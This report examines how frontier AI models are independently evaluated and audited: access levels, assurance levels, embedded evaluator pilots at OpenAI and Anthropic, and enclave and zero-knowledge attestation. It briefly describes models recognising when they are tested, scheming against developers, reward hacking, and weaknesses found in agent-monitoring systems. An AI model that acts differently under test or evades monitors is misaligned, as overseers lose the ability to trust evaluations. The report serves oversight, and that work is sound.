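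Connecticut has gone furthest. A law enacted in spring 2026 creates a pilot that lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five verifiers. Their certification would help a company in court but wouldn't fully protect it from liability. California's SB 813 would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed in the 2026 session. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

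AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically still choose and pay their verifier. Verifiers could then compete by being easy to satisfy. Supporters can answer that the government would revoke a lenient verifier's licence, which would be a severe penalty for a firm with no other business. That threat works only if officials can recognise leniency, so the government would need to recheck verifiers' work and employ staff who understood the checks. A legal shield would also make a lenient certificate more valuable to a company.

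#### Insurers

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. Assessors usually have an incentive to be favourable, but an insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money, even if nobody proved it had been dishonest. It would therefore have a reason to examine each model carefully and charge more for riskier ones. It could also compare many companies and refuse to cover the worst.

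But insurance policies cap payouts. Suppose a policy pays up to €1 billion and a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing €100 billion of damage. The expected damage to society is €100 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only €1 million, so it would have no financial reason to spend more than that each year on preventing the disaster. Insurers also have few past catastrophes from which to estimate such a risk. They seem better suited to frequent, moderate harms, such as faulty advice or data leaks, than to the systemic risks in the EU Code.

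#### Public institutes

A public institute such as AISI has no commercial fees to protect, and it can publish results that a company dislikes. It also has a reason to study harms to people who aren't anyone's customers. But it depends on ministers for its budget, and they may want AI companies to invest in their country. The American president, for example, increasingly treats US dominance in AI as central to his legacy, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). An institute without a legal right to test a model also needs the provider's consent, so it could lose access to the provider's next model if it publishes an unfavourable report.

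For catastrophic risks, the best-supported arrangement is one in which the provider neither chooses nor pays the evaluator, and someone else repeats a sample of the evaluator's work. A regulator could do this with private evaluators, public institutes or both. Until enough evaluators exist, a long appointment that the provider can't cancel would have some of the same effect.

### The White House accord

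Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. They now have to choose their own auditors. ("Super intelligence" is the term President Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI.)

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and have an internal team check that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

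The accord creates no new legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His AI adviser David Sacks credited them with "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, to put minimum internal standards for their controls in place. An auditor could therefore sign a contract before knowing what it will have to check, which would make it easier for the company to narrow the audit's scope later.

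Even the auditor's job is unclear. The White House said the companies would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That could mean the auditor monitors the models, or that only the internal team does. Checking whether a company's controls work is different from checking whether its model is safe, and a customer could easily mistake a good result on the controls for a finding that the model is safe.

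Desai criticises the accord for not defining who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her firm sells such assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open. An auditor that earned most of its income from the company it audits, or had helped to design that company's controls, could apparently still count as independent.

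The board committee is the accord's best protection, because an auditor that reports to independent directors is less exposed to pressure from the managers whose work it examines. But directors also have duties to shareholders, and the committee's reports needn't reach a regulator. The auditor's future fees are still at risk, and the accord adds no back-checks or fines. Honest reporting therefore depends mainly on the auditor's character, its reputation and ordinary law.

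American law adds little pressure to use outside assessors. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but neither law requires them to commission an independent assessment. According to AI Frontiers, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers that audit their risk management and report to federal overseers.

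The signatories could make their audits much more credible without waiting for a law. Each could publish the auditor's name and fee, the scope of the audit, and any other business the auditor has with the company. It could also appoint the auditor for several years, with no right to dismiss it over its findings. The contract could let the auditor publish its conclusions after removing details that would help an attacker. If a company discloses only that it has hired an auditor, outsiders will know that it met the deadline but not whether the auditor is free to criticise it.

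## How much access an evaluator needs

Even an independent evaluator can check only what the provider lets it see. How much it needs to see depends on the claim. Anyone with an account can test whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, but checking whether the provider properly monitored its own AI agents last month requires access to the provider's logs.

### Matching access to the claim

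*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three kinds. With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access adds the rest, including the activations (the numbers a model computes while producing an answer) and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further).

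Some claims need more than access to the model:

| Claim | Access that can test it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The product refuses harmful requests | The public interface | The tester misses a jailbreak that works |
| The model can't carry out a major cyberattack | A version without safeguards | The tester elicits too little |
| The model doesn't behave well only in tests | Model internals | The tester misreads them |
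| Training didn't reward deception | Training data, records and saved versions of the model | The provider picks an unrepresentative sample |
| The company monitors its own AI agents and acts on warnings | Logs, live systems and staff | Somebody conceals or forgets something |

An evaluator can test claims about the product as sold through its public interface alone. Reuters' reporters did this when they showed that Grok still produced sexualised images of real people. But limits on the number of requests may leave an evaluator with too few results to support a conclusion, and the product's safeguards hide what the underlying model could do.

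Grey-box access helps with dangerous answers that are too rare to show up in a sample. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can calculate the rate directly by multiplying the probabilities of each successive word in that answer. This works only for answers that the evaluator thinks to check.

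White-box access matters most when a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests models for deception, argues that evaluators need this access to counter evaluation awareness that doesn't show in the chain of thought. Evaluators with white-box access can change a model's activations while it runs, a technique called steering, and see whether its behaviour changes. They can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, as a criminal with a stolen copy might.

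Evaluators also need information and time. If they know which tests the company has already run, they can look for what those tests missed. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If an evaluator finds a bug in the test software on the fourth day of five, they may have to report either a doubtful result or none.

The EU Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access without defining the term. It mentions best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods as possible standards, and Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each. Black-box access with little information would be best practice and might suit a minor update. Grey-box access with substantial information would be the state of the art and would suit a model with a significant jump in ability. White-box access with comprehensive information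 would count as more innovative. If the AI Office agreed, a company that gave outsiders only black-box access to a much more capable model could struggle to call that appropriate. However, these levels are the researchers' own reading of the Code, and they expect the standards to change.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for how much readers can rely on an audit's conclusion. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) depend on access, but also on how long the auditors stay, whom they can question and whether they assume the company is honest.

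| Level | Length | Typical access | Rough cost | What readers still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Black-box, plus a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Most of what the company says |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box, internal records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | The samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditors |
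| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, continuous monitoring, any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | The company hasn't found an evasion technique that nobody foresaw |

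Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost estimates are very uncertain. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high assurance level does not mean the company did well.

OpenAI's statement that it paused "certain frontier training" for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident shows how the levels differ. An AAL-1 auditor would largely have to accept the statement. At this level, auditors run their own tests on several versions of one model, read documents and interview a few key people. They can find dangerous abilities that standard methods bring out and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork, but they can't tell whether the paperwork matches what staff do. A typical conclusion would be that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the model can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack.

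At AAL-2, the auditors could ask for records of how the company allocated its computing power and interview the engineers. They draw their conclusions mainly from direct evidence, rerun some of the company's tests, and confirm that the model they examined is the one on sale. This should expose carelessness and selective reporting. Deliberate concealment is harder to find, because the auditors see only samples. Suppose they examine a random 20 of the 200 safety decisions a company made in a year. If staff skipped a required check in 40 of the 200, the auditors have about a 99% chance of finding at least one case. If managers hid one serious breach, the auditors have only a 10% chance of having it in their sample.

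AAL-3 auditors could watch training runs and releases as they happened, so they would not need to rely on a sample for the largest decisions. With a full account of the company's computing power, they could probably confirm the pause themselves. They may examine any system, process or decision, and their certification lapses when something important changes. Several audit organisations take part, and an oversight body can inspect the audit. The remaining danger is sophisticated deception, such as the company tampering with the monitoring.

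At AAL-4, auditors would assume that the company may be cheating, so they would check whether it had falsified the records of the pause. Independent teams would inspect buildings at short notice, test the hardware for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues had in mind uses such as verifying an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

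"Frontier AI Auditing", published in January 2026, described AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as achievable and said AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. It said AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible without further research. It recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

One weakness of the scale is that it combines several kinds of access into a single level. An auditor might see training records at the depth of AAL-3 but talk to only a handful of approved employees, and the company could still advertise AAL-3. Readers therefore need to know the lowest level among the kinds of access that the conclusion depends on.

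### Why evaluators want to work inside the company

The European Commission defines an embedded evaluation as one in which qualified, independent external evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documentation. They assess systemic risks over an extended period. Until recently, most external evaluators tested a nearly finished model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model.

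Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model isn't enough. A model can cause serious harm inside the company long before its release. Many risks depend on the controls and habits around a model as much as on the model. And a model may recognize that it is being tested, which can distort the results. The Hugging Face hack illustrates the first two reasons, since it happened during internal testing and testing the finished model would have come too late.

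Training can also leave a model with problems that are easier to see while training is under way. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at GovAI, gives an example from OpenAI's o3. During part of the model's reinforcement learning, in which it learned from rewards, the rate at which its written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. An evaluator who sees only the final model can't tell when this tendency appeared or which training tasks encouraged it. If later training taught the model to stop writing such remarks, the evaluator might see no sign of the tendency.

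METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a leading AI company's internal systems in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor its AI agents, and found weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. METR said one of them would be "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. In October, METR reported that outsiders with deep access had also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

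In July and August, METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices. They had planned two days on site but stayed for six, because their early drafts raised questions and required a fuller set of records. They went through about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries with the help of AI agents, which were often unreliable. This analysis alone cost roughly $400,000, about what Brundage and colleagues estimate a whole AAL-1 audit would cost. Even so, the investigators couldn't query the model involved.

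These cases show that outsiders can find important things inside a company, but there are few of them, and nobody has tested how much the same people would have found remotely with the same documents. Charnock and colleagues accept that embedded evaluators could in theory work from elsewhere, but prefer the office because staff can answer questions quickly and a company can protect its secrets better on its own machines. Embedding adds less when the claim is about what a model can do. AISI did not need to work from OpenAI's offices to show that the Astra models could take over a hardened network.

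### Designing an embedded evaluation

The GovAI-led paper identifies seven questions that a company and its evaluators should settle before they start.

| Question | Some of the options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring, security controls, alignment, other areas | At least the first three |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three |
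| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When invited, on a schedule, after an event, unannounced | Always present, with extra investigations after serious incidents |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree all of these in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least quarterly |
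| Who hears serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government body |

The recommended standard is to give evaluators the same access as company staff who do similar work. The company should also give them anything else they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and it should tell them that reason.

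Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to combine information from systems, staff and documents because each can expose errors in the others. For example, a company's policy may state that somebody reviews every warning from a monitoring system. Evaluators would need the logs to check how many warnings were actually reviewed, and the engineer on duty can explain why some weren't.

The case for continuous assessment is that companies constantly change their internal systems, so a clean report from March may no longer apply in May. Short visits by invitation are also weaker because a company is more likely to invite evaluators when it expects a good result. Where continuous assessment isn't yet possible, the paper recommends regular reviews and additional reviews after important changes.

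Other industries already have inspectors on site. American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present, and each nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors. But those inspectors are government officials with legal powers, and a private evaluator who is there by agreement can be much easier to remove. Illinois' SB 315 requires large AI developers to have a third party audit their compliance every year, which is a stronger obligation than a voluntary promise but doesn't provide a continuous presence.

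Among its suggestions for reassuring companies, the paper mentions exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the findings are published. This seems unwise, because a company could sign up, learn the results and leave if they were bad. Readers would see a disproportionate number of good reports, much as they would if a company retested its model until it passed.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a more focused design, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. The proposal concerns scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they didn't intend. The advantage of this design is that evaluators have a definite question to answer in each report. If a company claims that training gave its model no incentive to undermine human control, for example,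 evaluators can look for training tasks that rewarded the model for undermining it.

A company doesn't usually make claims about problems it hasn't noticed. An evaluator who checks only the company's claims could confirm them all and still miss the most serious danger, so Apollo's design works best if evaluators can add their own claims. GovAI's broader model gives evaluators more freedom to investigate unexpected findings, though it may produce reports that are harder to compare.

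The AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the AEF-1 standard, concentrates on what would make embedded evaluators credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the company, control what they write, and disclose conflicts of interest. Their pay doesn't depend on their findings.
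2. The company brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them report disagreements.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the board. The company may redact only to protect critical interests, such as security and privacy, and only for a limited time.
4. The company can't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that will survive them.
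5. Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Some signatories, including the chief executive of Transluce, run organisations that would do this work and would gain if companies accepted these terms. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have less obvious commercial reasons to sign. The conditions are also close to what auditors expect elsewhere. The fifth condition is the most demanding and the one OpenAI's pilot is furthest from meeting.

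### The September pledges

The letter followed promises from the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators and promised an outside team "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. On 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. The AI Evaluator Forum also links to a statement by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

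Amodei's promise is the more specific of the two main pledges, because an outsider could check whether the desks, laptops and permissions exist. "Employee-like" leaves more room for interpretation, since a company's employees, from an intern to the head of safety, don't all have the same access.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 22 September OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to work by. One of the principles gives OpenAI time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, because early publication would help attackers. It is harder to justify when assessors find that OpenAI broke its own rules, because a software update can't fix that.

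### OpenAI's pilot

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
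| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the score) | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

Apollo's team alone will put 24 person-months into the pilot, about 35 times the working time of METR's three-week assessment at Anthropic. The team's work follows the claim-based design. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it.

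#### Independence and range

Transluce comes closest to the forum's first condition. It accepts no money from OpenAI, which pays only for computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce also has editorial control of its report. But OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a company could use them to exclude a known critic.

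Goodfire's role is different. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks a lot like contract work because OpenAI's researchers will use the findings to improve their models. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but OpenAI isn't an ordinary client because it might still buy the company. Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer without giving the public much independent evidence about them.

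Using four organisations with different methods partly meets the forum's second condition. But all four work on alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so the pilot's first phase offers little evidence about whether OpenAI's models could be stolen or could help someone make a biological weapon.

#### Redaction and disputes

The forum would allow redactions only to protect critical interests. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could cover nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees. Apollo's terms are better in one respect, because OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it can still ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Readers would then have to take Apollo's word for the finding, which is better than having to take OpenAI's, but nobody else could check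 it.

Both groups can tell readers when redactions have affected their conclusions. Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI refused. Apollo Research calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the agreement. They help because readers who know what an evaluator couldn't see are less likely to mistake a limited check for a full one.

The most damaging restriction on Transluce concerns models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's staff will have access to at least one, but they can't publish any results about it, so the public will learn nothing about these models from Transluce's report. Internal models can be dangerous before anyone outside the company knows about them, which is a large part of why evaluators want to be embedded.

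The Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the complete report. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or directly to the committee. This meets the forum's demand for contact with the board. It also means that a body within OpenAI's structure makes the final decision in a dispute between OpenAI and its evaluator.

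Transluce's summary of the terms doesn't mention protection against lawsuits, which is part of the forum's fourth condition. Transluce receives no fees from OpenAI, so OpenAI can't respond to an unwelcome report by withholding payment. But it could offer less access next time, because the two intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 and haven't settled the details.

#### What employees say

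Apollo can't publish information from its conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that if OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team ignored a warning during a training run. If the logs show the warning and no response to it, Apollo can publish the finding. If the team discussed the warning only in a meeting, Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm an accusation against itself. If OpenAI refuses, readers will learn that it declined to attest to something, but they may not learn what it was.

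Some rule of this kind is reasonable because employees can be mistaken, repeat rumours or know only part of a story, and careful investigators look for a second source anyway. But the rule gives OpenAI a say over the kind of evidence that is hardest to get any other way. A better version would let Apollo publish a claim alongside OpenAI's denial if several employees had made it separately.

OpenAI also controls which employees Apollo can speak to freely. If someone who isn't on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint about a manager may well decide not to contact them. This is why the forum's fifth condition calls for candid, direct conversations.

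#### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed its part of the pilot. Nightingale researchers said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Because the assessors themselves describe the restrictions, the criticism is hard to dismiss as uninformed about the terms.

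OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations don't yet have standards, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI for statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

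These are good reasons to start with a pilot, but not to describe it as employee-like access. Mowshowitz thinks the programme may well satisfy OpenAI's promises under the White House accord, which calls only for an outside auditor or evaluator of the company's controls. The pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge, which went further. Mowshowitz still welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it and the assessors are credible.

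Apollo's four months and its access to training records resemble AAL-2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale. But Apollo can speak only to certain people, which falls short of AAL-2's call for interviews with staff across the company. The pilot could therefore produce strong evidence about particular training runs but much weaker evidence about how OpenAI makes decisions.

### Secrecy, security and familiarity

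Companies have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. An embedded evaluator may overhear plans for a new product, learn a training method that competitors would pay for, or work with a version of a model that has no safeguards. Evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry ideas between them.

Embedding evaluators at the company can be safer than giving them remote access. Remote evaluators need passwords or access keys that thieves can steal, and the company can't easily supervise what happens on their computers. On site, the company can provide the laptops, keep evaluators away from unrelated projects and inspect what leaves the building. Charnock and colleagues also suggest a waiting period before evaluators can work for a competitor. With a strict enough rule, an evaluator might pose less risk than an employee who can change jobs at once.

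Some of these precautions make the evaluation worse. A company that logs what evaluators do on its laptops can learn their tests. The Commission can forbid such logging during its own evaluations, but private evaluators would have to negotiate a ban. A possible compromise is to show the logs to the company's security staff but not to the people who train and test its models. Methods that let outsiders check a claim without seeing the company's secrets could remove part of the conflict between security and good evaluation.

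Legal risk is harder to manage. A court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report that a security consultant had written about a data breach. AI companies may fear that people suing them will obtain an evaluator's notes, though they can't expect much sympathy if the notes record real wrongdoing. But as long as embedding is voluntary, companies that agree to it take on a risk that others avoid, which is an argument for requiring it of all leading developers.

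Evaluators' presence can also change what they came to observe. Employees may become more careful about what they say in meetings or move awkward discussions to a private channel. Unannounced visits give employees less time to prepare, but they are difficult to arrange because evaluators need security checks and equipment. A permanent team could look at any log or attend any meeting with little notice.

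The longer evaluators stay at a company, the more likely they are to see things as it does. They eat with its staff, depend on their help and may hope to work there. The FAA deferred to Boeing even though it had far more legal authority than a guest evaluator has. Joint research can create similar ties. Apollo Research had worked with OpenAI on the company's methods for preventing scheming, so it is well qualified to examine them but also has some stake in their success.

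Replacing evaluators regularly would help, but some expertise would be lost. If a newcomer needs three months to learn a company's systems, that takes up half of a six-month posting but only an eighth of a two-year one. Charnock and colleagues suggest another safeguard, which is to have coworkers who aren't embedded review the findings. These reviewers have no friends at the company to disappoint, and they can ask why a problem described as serious in the first draft became moderate in the second.

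### The AI Office's workshop

The Commission can already demand this depth of access for its own evaluations, but it has few staff to carry them out. Embedded private evaluators could examine far more if companies admitted them on adequate terms.

The AI Office will hold an online workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. The European Commission's announcement lists questions about what qualifications evaluators need, what they should be able to see and for how long, and when a provider may redact or delay a report. It also covers waiting periods between jobs, the rotation of individual evaluators, and whether a regulator should grade them. Another question is how to take account of work that evaluators did under confidentiality agreements, which is difficult in a field where much of the relevant experience is secret.

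The answers could have legal consequences, because the workshop is meant to establish the state of the art in embedded evaluation. If the AI Office decides that embedding is the state of the art for evaluating loss of control, it could ask a company that signed the Code of Practice why its evaluators tested only a finished model through an API. The workshop won't by itself create a duty to embed evaluators, and the Code contains no requirement that specific.

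The AI Office will choose participants based on written proposals, and particularly wants to hear from people who have carried out embedded evaluations or will do so soon. These people know the practical problems best, but there are few of them, most have worked with the companies they would evaluate, and they would benefit from a standard that matches their own methods. The Office will also draw on the views of providers, who have an interest in narrow access. It could test both sides' proposals against OpenAI's pilot, for example by asking who should decide if the company refuses an evaluator's request to speak to an employee.

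## Technical proofs that reduce the need for trust

An evaluator can spend months inside a company and still not know which model its customers are using. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and OpenAI launched the model a few days later. Customers have no way to confirm that OpenAI didn't change the weights in between, although there is no reason to think it did. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that outside evaluators also can't tell whether the public gets the version they examined.

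A provider can save money by quietly serving something other than the model customers expect. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists four ways to do this: using a smaller model at busy times, storing weights at lower precision, shortening the context and reducing the reasoning budget. If the provider does this only occasionally, customers can't detect it from the text they receive. The results of a safety test on the original model may not hold for the substitute.

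Several tools can close part of this gap without giving outsiders the model:

| Tool | What it can show | What outsiders must still trust | Model size in demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected area of a chip | A given test produced a given score on given weights | The chip's maker and the software on it | 8 billion parameters, compressed |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights fixed in advance produced a given output | The cryptography and the proof software | 400 billion parameters |
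| Statistical comparison | An interface's answers differ from a reference model's | The reference, and that the provider doesn't recognise the test | 70 billion parameters in simulations |
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has changed an entry since its publication | Whoever wrote the entry | Doesn't depend on the model |

### A fingerprint for the weights

Most of these tools rely on a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. If someone changes a single weight in a model's file, the hash changes completely. Nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the weights, or find different weights with the same hash. A provider that publishes the hash therefore commits itself to one exact set of weights without revealing them.

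A hash of a model's weights identifies exactly which model a safety claim covers. It would distinguish the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview that shared a name, as long as their weights differed. But even a harmless correction changes the hash, so a provider that updates its model every week would need either a new test each time or an argument that the old result still applies.

The hash alone proves very little. Someone still has to show that the evaluator tested those weights and that customers are using them.

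### One audit, step by step

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that makes both connections. It uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Suppose a provider wants to keep its weights secret, and an evaluator wants to keep its questions secret so that the provider can't train on them.

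1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement of what software is running and which key belongs to it. This is remote attestation. The provider and the evaluator check the signature and compare the software with the published version.
3. The provider sends its weights and the evaluator sends its test, both encrypted so that only the enclave can open them.
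4. The enclave computes hashes of the weights, the code and the questions. It then runs the test and produces one overall score.
5. The chip signs a statement that ties those hashes to the score, and the enclave publishes the statement in a public log.
6. Later, the provider loads the model into another enclave to serve customers. This enclave computes the hash again and stops if it doesn't match the one in the log. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking the prompt, the reply, the model and the score.

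Neither side sees the other's secret, and the customer learns that the reply came from the model that received the score. But the customer can learn this only if the provider serves customers from enclaves; otherwise, the signed score may describe a model that nobody uses.

#### Trusting the chip maker

The signature can be trusted only if the chip is secure. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclaves, and their prototype requires everyone to trust Amazon, which makes the enclave technology. Song objects that attestation moves trust to the chip vendor instead of removing the need for it, and that it doesn't cover some AI chips, including Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

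Moving trust from the provider to a chip maker can still be worthwhile, because the chip maker usually has less to gain from a particular model passing a particular test. A chip maker that had invested in the provider would be less credible. The parties could also repeat the audit on chips from several makers, so that a false result would go unnoticed only if it appeared on all of them. But this increases the risk of a leak, because a flaw in any one of those chips could expose the model's weights or the test questions.

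#### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, compressed to 4 bits per weight. Their enclave ran on ordinary processors, which are poorly suited to this work, and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip (GPU). Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The enclave itself only roughly doubled the cost, and the rest of the increase came from not using a GPU. They think a version on suitable GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they haven't measured it.

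Even the prototype's costs are small for a few hundred short questions. But AISI's cyber tests use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At the prototype's speed and price, an attempt of that length would cost $5,800 and take more than a year and a half.

Compression can weaken a model, so an audit of a compressed copy may not reflect the original. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. Under the protocol, a provider can have an enclave compress its model and sign a statement that the small copy came from the original. The provider can then audit the copy and serve the original. The signature shows where the copy came from, but not that it behaves like the original. In a test for dangerous abilities, the weaker copy could stay below a threshold that the original would exceed.

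Providers may build some of the necessary hardware for other reasons. Anthropic says it is building "Confidential Inference", in which only servers proven trustworthy can read customers' data. The aim is to protect that data and the model's weights from theft, but similar servers could also run an evaluator's test.

### Proofs that don't depend on a chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. As *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains, a provider can use one to prove that its secret model has a certain property, such as a level of accuracy, on a given set of test data. The proof relies on mathematics, so nobody has to trust the machine that produced it.

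Random checks make it possible to verify a huge computation without repeating it. Language models spend most of their computation multiplying large tables of numbers. If a provider claims that multiplying tables A and B gives C, a checker can pick a random list of numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. In arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number of about 2 billion, a wrong C would pass less than once in 2 billion tries. Proof systems combine many such checks to cover a whole model, and zero-knowledge systems also mask the numbers so that the checker never sees the model's weights.

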